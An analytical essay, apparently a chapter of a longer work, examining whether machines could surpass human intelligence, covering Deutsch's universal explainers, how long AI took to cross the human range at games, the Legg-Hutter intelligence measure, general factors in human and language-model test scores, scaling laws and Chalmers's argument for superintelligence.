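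So far, the history of language models looks more like what Christiano expected. Programmers paid for models that wrote mediocre code years before anyone announced AGI. But this is evidence only about progress up to the human level. Developers can also select for the wrong thing without realising it. There could still be a leap if somebody finds a simple change that makes models much better at research.

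### Whether people can already understand everything

Computers cross a threshold of universality when they can run any program. A pocket calculator will never play chess, however long it runs. But a cheap phone has crossed the threshold, so it can compute anything the largest supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. The only way to improve on a universal computer is to make it faster or give it more memory.

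In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up in connection with brain emulation, argues that people have crossed a similar line. He calls them "universal explainers". Roughly, his argument is:

1. Whatever a superintelligent machine does when it thinks is a computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
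3. So the machine can be better than a person only in speed and memory, and people can make up for that by using computers of their own.
4. People can also create explanations, and no subject is closed to them in principle.

Deutsch concludes that no mind could have ideas that people are inherently unable to grasp. He thinks that supposing otherwise means believing that part of the world has no explanation, which is much like believing in the supernatural.

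Searle's man in the Chinese room exposes a gap between steps 2 and 4. He carries out a computation perfectly and understands none of it. Someone who worked through a superintelligent machine's thoughts with pencil and paper might be in the same position. The theory of computation supports the claim that people can execute any program, but it has no theorem about which ideas people can understand. Deutsch's best evidence that they can understand any idea is that they have come to understand stars and atoms, although no ancestor of ours ever needed to. But this evidence consists only of things people have managed to understand, so it would look much the same if there were others they never could.

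The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more modest version in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than other people would be very impressive. But he denied that a history made by such minds would be wholly beyond our understanding, since we could follow it by playing it in extreme slow motion. That is still a serious handicap, because a mathematician who spent a fifty-year career following the thoughts of a machine that fast would get through less than two days of them.

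Nick Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a mind could be better than ours in more than speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality. One of his reasons is the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still not learn physics. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold and people above it. Bostrom's other evidence is harder for Deutsch to accommodate. Some people with otherwise normal minds lack a single ability, such as recognising a simple tune. There could equally be abilities that every human lacks without anyone noticing.

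A tone-deaf person can identify a tune by measuring its frequencies, as Deutsch might answer, but she is unlikely to write a good one that way. Limits on working memory create the same problem. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. Paper stores many more, but a person still has to look at them a few at a time. Imagine a chess player who can see any square, but only one at a time. With enough notes she has all the information her opponent has and could in principle play just as well, but she would actually miss threats that a child could see. Likewise, a scientist who can compare only five facts at once may never notice a pattern that involves fifty, even if she could easily check it once someone pointed it out.

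A large enough difference in memory may therefore have the same effect as a difference in quality. Bostrom accepts something close to universality in the long run, since he thinks a superintelligence that was only faster than humans could eventually design one of higher quality. People might also do so given enough time, but Deutsch's argument does not show that a scientist competing with such a machine would have that time.

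### Proofs that their authors cannot explain

Mathematics is a good place to look for ideas beyond human understanding, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. Genewein and colleagues mention a single OpenAI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for 2027 in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that settle major open questions, even for authors who do not understand the question, its field or why anyone cares about it. The committee fears a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

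Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how they overcame the difficulties. They may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

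The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. STOC's public list has 1,665. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos would last 555 to 833 hours in total. The committee has 99 members.

None of this shows that machines have had ideas people cannot grasp. An author who does not understand a proof may not have tried, and the video rule would be pointless if the committee thought trying was hopeless. In that respect, the conference's experience fits what Deutsch and Aaronson expect. It also shows how quickly time becomes the limit. If a machine can find a proof in a day and a specialist needs a month to absorb it, specialists will fall further behind every day, even though they could understand any one of the proofs.

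Stronger evidence for quality superintelligence would be a computer-verified proof that good mathematicians still could not explain to each other after years of work, even with AI tutors. Proofs from 2026 cannot meet that standard yet, because mathematicians have had only months to study them.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky expects machines to pass through the human level quickly, though they might linger there even if much better minds are possible. He places the village idiot and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee and the mouse far below. All human brains share one design, so the gap between a dull person and a genius should be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a dull person. An engineer whose machine matched the village idiot would therefore soon have one that matched Einstein.

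The research project AI Impacts tested this idea on tasks where machines have already crossed the human range, from a beginner to the best living person. It found that the crossing often took decades.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
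| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program was rated about 800, typical of a beginner, though the source for that rating is not very reliable. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person before or since. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that does not establish that machines had already passed the best human players, because a player can win one match against a stronger opponent.

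The other dates are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) uses a match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which did not play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends with AlphaStar's victory over a strong professional who was not the world's best, so the full crossing may have taken longer.

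ImageNet is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's level by having five people label photographs, with five guesses allowed for each. The median volunteer got 19% wrong, and a person who had practised on hundreds of pictures got 5.1% wrong. The best program got 15.3% wrong in 2012, and a program from 2015 got 4.5% wrong. But hardly anyone trains seriously to label photographs, and the human range in chess would also be narrower if so few people trained for it. A gifted and devoted person may be able to do far better than the top of this range.

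MIRI uses Go to make the opposite point. Its essay notes that machines took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It also notes that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, started from scratch and played better than any person after three days. Both sets of figures can be right, because Grace measures from beginner to champion, and most of those thirty years passed before machines reached professional level. If the human range covers only people who have devoted their lives to Go, machines crossed it very quickly. The three days cover only one training run of a finished design and leave out the decades people spent finding that design.

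How long machines take to cross the human range also depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose that going from beginner to champion at some task requires a million times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget would need 34 years. But they estimate that effective computation, which also counts larger budgets and better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would shorten the crossing to six years. The decades that chess took are therefore a poor guide to how long machines will spend in the human range now, even for tasks where the range is just as wide.

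Yudkowsky's argument from the similarity of human brains is also weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares brains with bodies. All runners have nearly the same body, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In some laboratories, the most productive researchers have been at least ten times as productive as the least. Such gaps may come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation, rather than from intelligence being easy to improve. Someone can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but cannot make it better by adding one. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same structure as a healthy one, but an engineer who had built a machine only as capable as the brain-dead one would still have almost all the work to do. AI Impacts concludes that variation among people is weak evidence of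 how hard it is to get a machine from one human level to another.

### ARC-AGI-3 and uneven ability

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is a more recent case. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, up from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, and became the first model to reach 100%, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

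This is much faster than the progress in chess, but it does not span the human range. The human baseline is the median player, so a perfect score does not show how a model would compare with the best player. The speed is evidence against the idea that progress slows as machines approach the level of an ordinary person, at least on tasks like these. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation of little warning, since anyone who looked only at the scores in March would have thought the models hopeless. Part of the jump may have come from developers training models on similar games once they had seen the format.

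A more general objection is that all these tasks are special. Most of AI Impacts' examples are games, which have fixed rules and clear winners, and the project warns that progress may be less gradual elsewhere. Any list of crossing times is also biased, because it leaves out tasks that machines have not finished crossing. When AI Impacts compiled its examples, robots that handle objects were still slow and clumsy after decades of work, and were not expected to reach normal human ability soon. Including such tasks would raise the average crossing time. Other tasks are missing because there is too little data. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to measure more crossings but changed course, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, which left no record of when the programs passed beginners.

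A program can match people on a test without matching them at the job. In diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye, Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, dates the first automatic detector to 1996 and the first to equal specialists, made by Google, to 2016. (She describes this as about ten years, but her dates are twenty years apart.) The BBC's *Could AI help prevent diabetes-related sight loss?* reports that Google's system performed very differently when tried in Thailand, because it needed perfect images and the clinics had dirty lenses and uneven lighting. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, has a similar problem. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, describes a later study that accepted more than one correct label for a picture and found that, on photographs of objects, the median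 person scored 99% and the best program of the time 95%.

Even the first retinopathy program caught more diseased eyes than specialists do on average (88% compared with about 82%), but it also raised more false alarms. If diagnosing one disease has no single point at which a machine reaches the human level, intelligence as a whole is even less likely to have one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the practice of ranking people and machines on a single scale with the human level as a point on it. MIRI expects machines to far surpass people, but it also thinks "human-level" is a poor description of the systems along the way, because they will mix superhuman skills with subhuman ones.

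The unevenness of machines' abilities across tasks makes a general stall at the human level less likely, since a machine stuck on one task may still be improving on many others. It also makes a sudden arrival of human-level AI less likely. A company that can automate proofs may still need people to judge which theorems are worth proving, and the slowest step limits the whole project. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that human-level AI will bring a single great change, and think a series of changes is more plausible.

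## Whether intelligence is one general ability that grows with scale

A machine that proves theorems but cannot clear a table is hard to place on any scale of intelligence. But Chalmers's premises describe systems as more or less intelligent than people, and so do most predictions that bigger computers will bring superintelligence. These predictions assume that abilities at different tasks are correlated closely enough for one number to summarise them, and that this number rises when developers use more computation. Either assumption could hold without the other. Models might improve with scale at every task but at unrelated rates, or they might share a general ability that more computation does little to raise.

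### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to put every possible agent on one scale. After surveying psychologists' definitions of intelligence, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed it mathematically. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, but if they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

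The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

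Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favoured simple ones on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for expecting simple patterns.

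Suppose that only two tasks exist. One is a row of ten buttons, of which the same one always pays, and its shortest program is 3 bits long. The other is chess, at 10 bits. (Real chess would need far more.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess specialist that never learns anything new earns 0.9 at chess and 0.1 on the buttons. A simple learner that repeats whatever paid last time earns 0.6 on the buttons and nothing at chess. Their scores are

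Specialist: 0.1 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.013

Learner: 0.6 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.075

The learner scores more than five times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise place IBM's Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still play well, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is set up to handle information from human senses, so they suggest a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

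The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every turn, it considers all the computable environments that fit what it has seen so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if K were known, the remaining calculation would be too long to carry out. The score has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can only approach the score's true value in the limit, so turning the definition into a test is not straightforward.

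### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a "reference machine", in effect a programming language. They note that switching machines can add at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator can change some weights a millionfold.

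A second reference machine might have the rules of chess built in but need a longer program for the buttons. If chess takes 2 bits on this machine and the buttons take 9, the weights become 1/4 and 1/512. The specialist now scores about 0.225 and the learner about 0.001. The specialist's score has gone from a fifth of the learner's to nearly 200 times as high, even though neither agent has changed.

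Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI built on one reference machine can also score close to the minimum when measured with another. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If this environment has a very short program on AIXI's reference machine, AIXI assigns it a high probability from the start. As long as the policy earns enough reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns whether the reward would really stop. In one case, it keeps predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get about half.

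Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-authored the result that it is only a relative standard of intelligence. He and Leike call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a defender of the formula could say that nobody would choose one. But nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural machine. One could require that a natural machine have a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but then the ranking would depend on which machine counts as ordinary.

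Even with a sensible choice, the formula is ill suited to comparing people with superintelligent machines. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits (about twelve characters of text), but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. If a person and a far more capable machine both did nearly as well as possible in environments that simple, their scores would be nearly equal, whatever the machine could do in a chemistry laboratory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weighting in principle. It supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

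A single scale of intelligence can be defined only after someone has decided which tasks matter and how much. Without such weights, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that across all computable environments no agent meets this standard against any other, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards its particular behavior and punishes all other behavior.

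### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997, extend this point. For example, a program might see the first seven bits of an eight-bit string, 0101010, and have to predict the last. Only two strings begin this way, 01010101 and 01010100. If every string is equally likely, either prediction is right half the time. The same is true of all 128 possible beginnings. Across all strings, any predictor will therefore be right exactly 50% of the time, whether it expects patterns to continue, expects them to break or tosses a coin.

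Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that claims true generality. They also make this argument in terms of resources, saying that an approach that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

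The usual reply is that the theorem averages over a world very unlike ours. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, and a string picked at random is almost certainly noise. An ordinary compression program, by contrast, shrinks English text to less than half its size. A predictor that relies on patterns does as well as any other on noise and better on text. It does worse only on strings specially arranged to break every pattern, which are rare outside mathematics.

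The theorem establishes that learning requires assumptions, but an assumption as broad as "simple regularities tend to persist" can be enough for physics, cooking and law. The theorem also doesn't count against people or machines in particular, because by its standard both predict no better than chance.

The argument about energy has a similar weakness. It depends on each task needing its own share, but a child who has learned to count apples does not have to learn again to count pears. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but add that it can also hurt, because tasks may compete for the same capacity in a network. How much tasks have in common is an empirical question.

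### LeCun against Hassabis

One of Goldfeder's co-authors is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are missing. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange.

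LeCun also supports his point with a calculation. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are N = 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^N ways to sort them into two groups. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these. The calculation is correct, but the same limit applies to the largest computer anyone could build, so it gives no reason to think that people are narrower than machines.

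Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the brain and today's large AI models are both roughly Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that such systems could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

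Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough time or memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people, but it is now easy to write a program that beats him.

Hassabis's sense of "general" is too weak to support a scale of intelligence, because an old laptop is also a universal computer and so would be as general as a person. LeCun's sense is so strong that no physical system could meet it. Neither sense helps predict whether a machine that overtakes people at programming will also overtake them at chemistry, which is what someone worried or excited about superintelligence wants to know.

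Someone can deny that general intelligence exists and still expect machines to surpass people at everything. In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do and could learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They deliberately leave open what counts as useful. Once it had done its learning, such a machine would probably satisfy Chalmers's definition of AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person.

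They do dispute that one system should do everything. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and their best example is AlphaFold, a program built only to predict the shapes of proteins. But they allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each question to a different part of its network. Many large language models already work this way. A program that contains a thousand specialists and picks the right one each time would behave much like a generalist, so a behavioural measure would treat them alike.

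### Skill and the efficiency of learning

The engineer François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may beat everyone, but much of the credit belongs to the practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". In simplified form, it is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

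(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations differ from those the system has already met. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game. Both start with built-in knowledge worth ten games of practice, but one needs ten games to learn and the other needs 10,000. This measure rates the quick learner about 500 times as intelligent, because it divides skill by the sum of built-in knowledge and practice, which is 20 games for the quick learner and 10,010 for the other.

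Judging intelligence by how efficiently someone learns captures a difference that test scores miss. Most people would call a student who learns Finnish in a month cleverer than one who takes twenty years, even if both end up speaking it equally well. This view also fits ARC-AGI-3, which scores players on how few actions they need.

The denominator is hard to measure, though. Chollet wanted to compare people and machines that start from the same prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure what a language model already knows about a new game after reading a large part of the internet. It is also unclear whether that reading counts as prior knowledge or experience, for the same reason that it is unclear whether training resembles evolution or childhood. If it counts as experience, language models are extremely inefficient learners, but if it counts as prior knowledge, a trained model can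 still learn new tasks quickly.

How efficiently a machine learns often does not matter for the consequences of AI. A machine that took a thousand lifetimes to learn chemistry is still good at chemistry, and engineers can copy it once it has learned. Efficiency matters where experience is scarce, as in a new field of research or in a job where every failure is expensive. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, made a related point in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he said that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience. Goldfeder and colleagues also use speed of learning as their measure. They disagree with Chollet about whether human performance should be the reference point, since they see no reason why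 the most capable machines should be good at the same things as people.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

All these proposals treat intelligence as doing tasks or learning to do them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to this in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), where she describes asking Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In her view, calling such systems superhuman devalues people. She argues that a machine may be superhuman in speed or accuracy without being more than human, and that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system.

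Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so he can accept Vallor's complaint insofar as it is about consciousness. But empathy and moral intelligence also show in behaviour. A good nurse can tell that a patient who says she is fine is frightened, and a good friend knows when to say nothing. Hardly any AI tests measure these abilities, partly because nobody can mark the answers automatically. Someone who calls a system superhuman because of its proofs and programs implicitly gives these abilities a weight of zero. Changing the weights may change the ranking, as Leike and Hutter's result suggests.

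### The general factor in people

Psychologists have found that when ranking people by intelligence, the weights given to different abilities matter much less in practice than in theory, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and attributed it to a general ability, which he called *g*. Scores for vocabulary, mental arithmetic and rotating shapes all correlate positively, so their average ranks people in much the same order whichever tests one includes.

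A general factor is the single dimension that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across a set of tests. Its size depends on the correlations. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, a standard method (principal component analysis) gives the share of the variation along this dimension as

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

for k tests. With ten tests and correlations of 0.4, this is (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46%. Real sets of human tests typically give a figure a little under a half. That leaves plenty of room for people who are much better at some things than at others. Spearman's rival Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities, including word fluency, memory and perceptual speed, but according to Legg and Hutter's survey many psychologists now combine the two views. In this picture, *g* sits at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

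The general factor describes a pattern in test scores, and that pattern need not come from a single thing in the brain. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise from many unrelated abilities. Suppose there are a hundred independent abilities, and each test draws on fifty of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A large general factor then appears, although the example includes no general ability. Chalmers mentions the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has argued for a similar reason that *g* is an artefact of the method.

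It also describes only how people differ, not what they have in common. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or follow a conversation, so these abilities contribute little to the variation, though they took a very long time to evolve and engineers struggled with them for decades. And a correlation that holds among people may not hold among machines. People who can multiply large numbers in their heads tend to be good at reasoning in general, but a pocket calculator can multiply large numbers without any general reasoning ability.

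### A general factor in AI models

Developers test language models on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can look for a general factor in the same way. In 2023 David Ilić analysed scores for 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 88 from an older one. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation, nearly twice the usual human figure. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of 0.49.

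Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac followed this up in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), using 591 models and twelve tests. They chose the tests to match categories psychologists use for people, such as reasoning with unfamiliar problems, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Scores on the tests correlated positively, and a general factor again emerged, along with a smaller one for knowledge and language. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac cautioned that the general factor may reflect achievement rather than intelligence, because a model trained on more text may simply have acquired more knowledge.

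A bigger difficulty is the mix of models tested. If researchers gave a set of tests to children aged four to eighteen, vocabulary would correlate strongly with the ability to throw a ball, because older children are better at both. Among children of the same age, the correlation would nearly vanish. A leaderboard resembles the mixed-age group because it contains small and large models, old and new. Many are slightly altered versions of the same few originals, so the number of independent cases is much lower than 591. The general factor may largely reflect how much computation and good data each developer used.

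A psychologist would treat this as a flaw, since the factor may not be a property of the models themselves. But it is close to what forecasters of superintelligence want to know. If more computation and better data raise scores on nearly everything at once, developers do not need a separate breakthrough for each ability. The leaderboard can show that scores rise together, although it cannot show the cause.

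Ho and colleagues made use of the pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Benchmarks become useless once the best models score close to 100%, so no single test covers many years of progress. Ho and colleagues joined the tests together by assuming that each model has one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one for its difficulty, D, together with a number α for how sharply scores rise near that difficulty. The expected score is

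1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α set to 1, a model two units above that difficulty scores 88%, and one two units below scores 12%. Even if an early model and a recent one have no test in common, researchers can calculate the gap in capability between them if models from the years between took both the old tests and the new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolating progress. They also cite the study's estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of six a year.

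This method can show that one number per model predicts most scores reasonably well, but it can't by itself show that there is only one dimension, because it assumes one. The units are also a matter of convention. Chalmers remarks that if intelligence explodes on one measure, it almost certainly doesn't on some other measure, perhaps the logarithm of the first. We therefore can't tell from a straight line on a capability chart whether the consequences in the world are growing steadily or ever faster.

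*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, looks for patterns in AI models' benchmark scores that a single measure of ability misses. The dimension that explained most of the variation in scores looked like general capability. A second dimension explained most of what remained. Models at one end of it were good at acting as agents, for example by using software to complete a task with many steps, but comparatively weak at interpreting images and at mathematics. The second dimension is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out at that end.

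The second dimension probably reflects what companies chose to work on. Anthropic, for example, concentrated on programming and agents, and its models became good at them. If such choices do explain the second dimension, developers can alter the balance between abilities, and could alter it much more if they wanted to. The general factor among models would then also partly reflect commercial choices, because every large developer has been trying to sell an assistant that can do a bit of everything. As a result, nobody has found out how narrow a very powerful model could be.

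All these studies include only tasks that someone has made into a benchmark. A set of tests that also covered folding laundry, comforting a patient and running a company for a year might well produce a smaller general factor.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict fairly accurately how much a model will gain from more computation, at least at the task it trains on. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, its data or the computation used in training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that

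L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is easier to interpret after converting it to e^(−L), which is roughly the probability that the model gives to the correct token, using a geometric average. The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of scale removes, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

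| Adjustable values | Tokens | Training operations | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 16% |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 18% |

From the first row to the second, and again from the second to the third, computation increases a hundredfold and the distance from the floor halves. Returns therefore diminish steeply but smoothly, and the formula has no special point at the human level.

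The last steps of such a table are less reliable than the first. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data reconstructed from the original charts. Their version predicts a loss of 1.89 for the third row, and its floor of 1.82 is higher than the loss the original formula predicts for that row. Two curves that agree closely within the range of the experiments can differ noticeably a few powers of ten beyond it. Any such formula also holds only for a given design and a given kind of text.

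This regularity supports Chalmers's extension premise, that machines more intelligent than any person will follow soon after human-level ones. He argues that engineers will probably reach human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible in this sense, since improving the process does not produce more intelligent children, and neither is brain emulation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, and a scaling law predicts how much a given amount of extra computation should improve a model. But the predicted improvement is in loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next word, and worries about superintelligence concern other abilities.

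The same fall in a model's error rate can produce a large or small gain in ability, depending on the task. Suppose a job takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 2% of the time will finish the job 13% of the time. Halving the error to 1% raises this to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. A modest and predictable improvement per step has turned a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. For a job of two steps, the same improvements would raise the success rate only from 96% to 99%.

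The loss is also an average over all the training text. Like the Legg-Hutter score, it is weighted, in this case by how often each subject comes up. A model could become much better at organic chemistry and the loss would barely change, because so little of the text is about that subject. Conversely, most of a fall in the loss might come from better guesses about style and spelling.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that language models have no great future because errors accumulate over long tasks. If a model makes an error with probability e at each token, its chance of getting through n tokens without one is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, so long tasks should be hopeless. This argument assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes, but a model that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and fix the fault, much as a human programmer does. The AI system that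 translated a 500,000-line program must have made and corrected many mistakes along the way.

Even people who trust the scaling laws therefore do not know how ability will grow with further computation. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. Each equal gain in ability might require multiplying computation by a constant factor, so exponentially growing computation would produce only steady progress. Or ability might grow in proportion to computation, and so exponentially too. They report that scaling laws have predicted benchmark results very well over limited ranges, with results usually rising steeply and then reaching a plateau, but that simple laws have sometimes broken down. Results may plateau just because the benchmark has no harder questions left.

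### An argument that does not need general intelligence

Chalmers anticipated that readers might reject the idea of measuring intelligence, and showed that the argument for superintelligence does not depend on it. The argument requires only two capacities, which he calls G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. H can be any capacity that people care about, as long as producing enough G can produce more H. For instance, G might be skill at programming, and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning.

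To make this precise, let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x could give to a system it creates. The argument goes:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves. Say it has δ times as much, where δ is greater than 1.
2. Along the chain of systems that follows, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor.
3. The first machine can therefore create one with at least δ² times the human level, that one can create another with δ³ times, and so on.
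4. For any level of H, there is a level of G high enough to bring it about.
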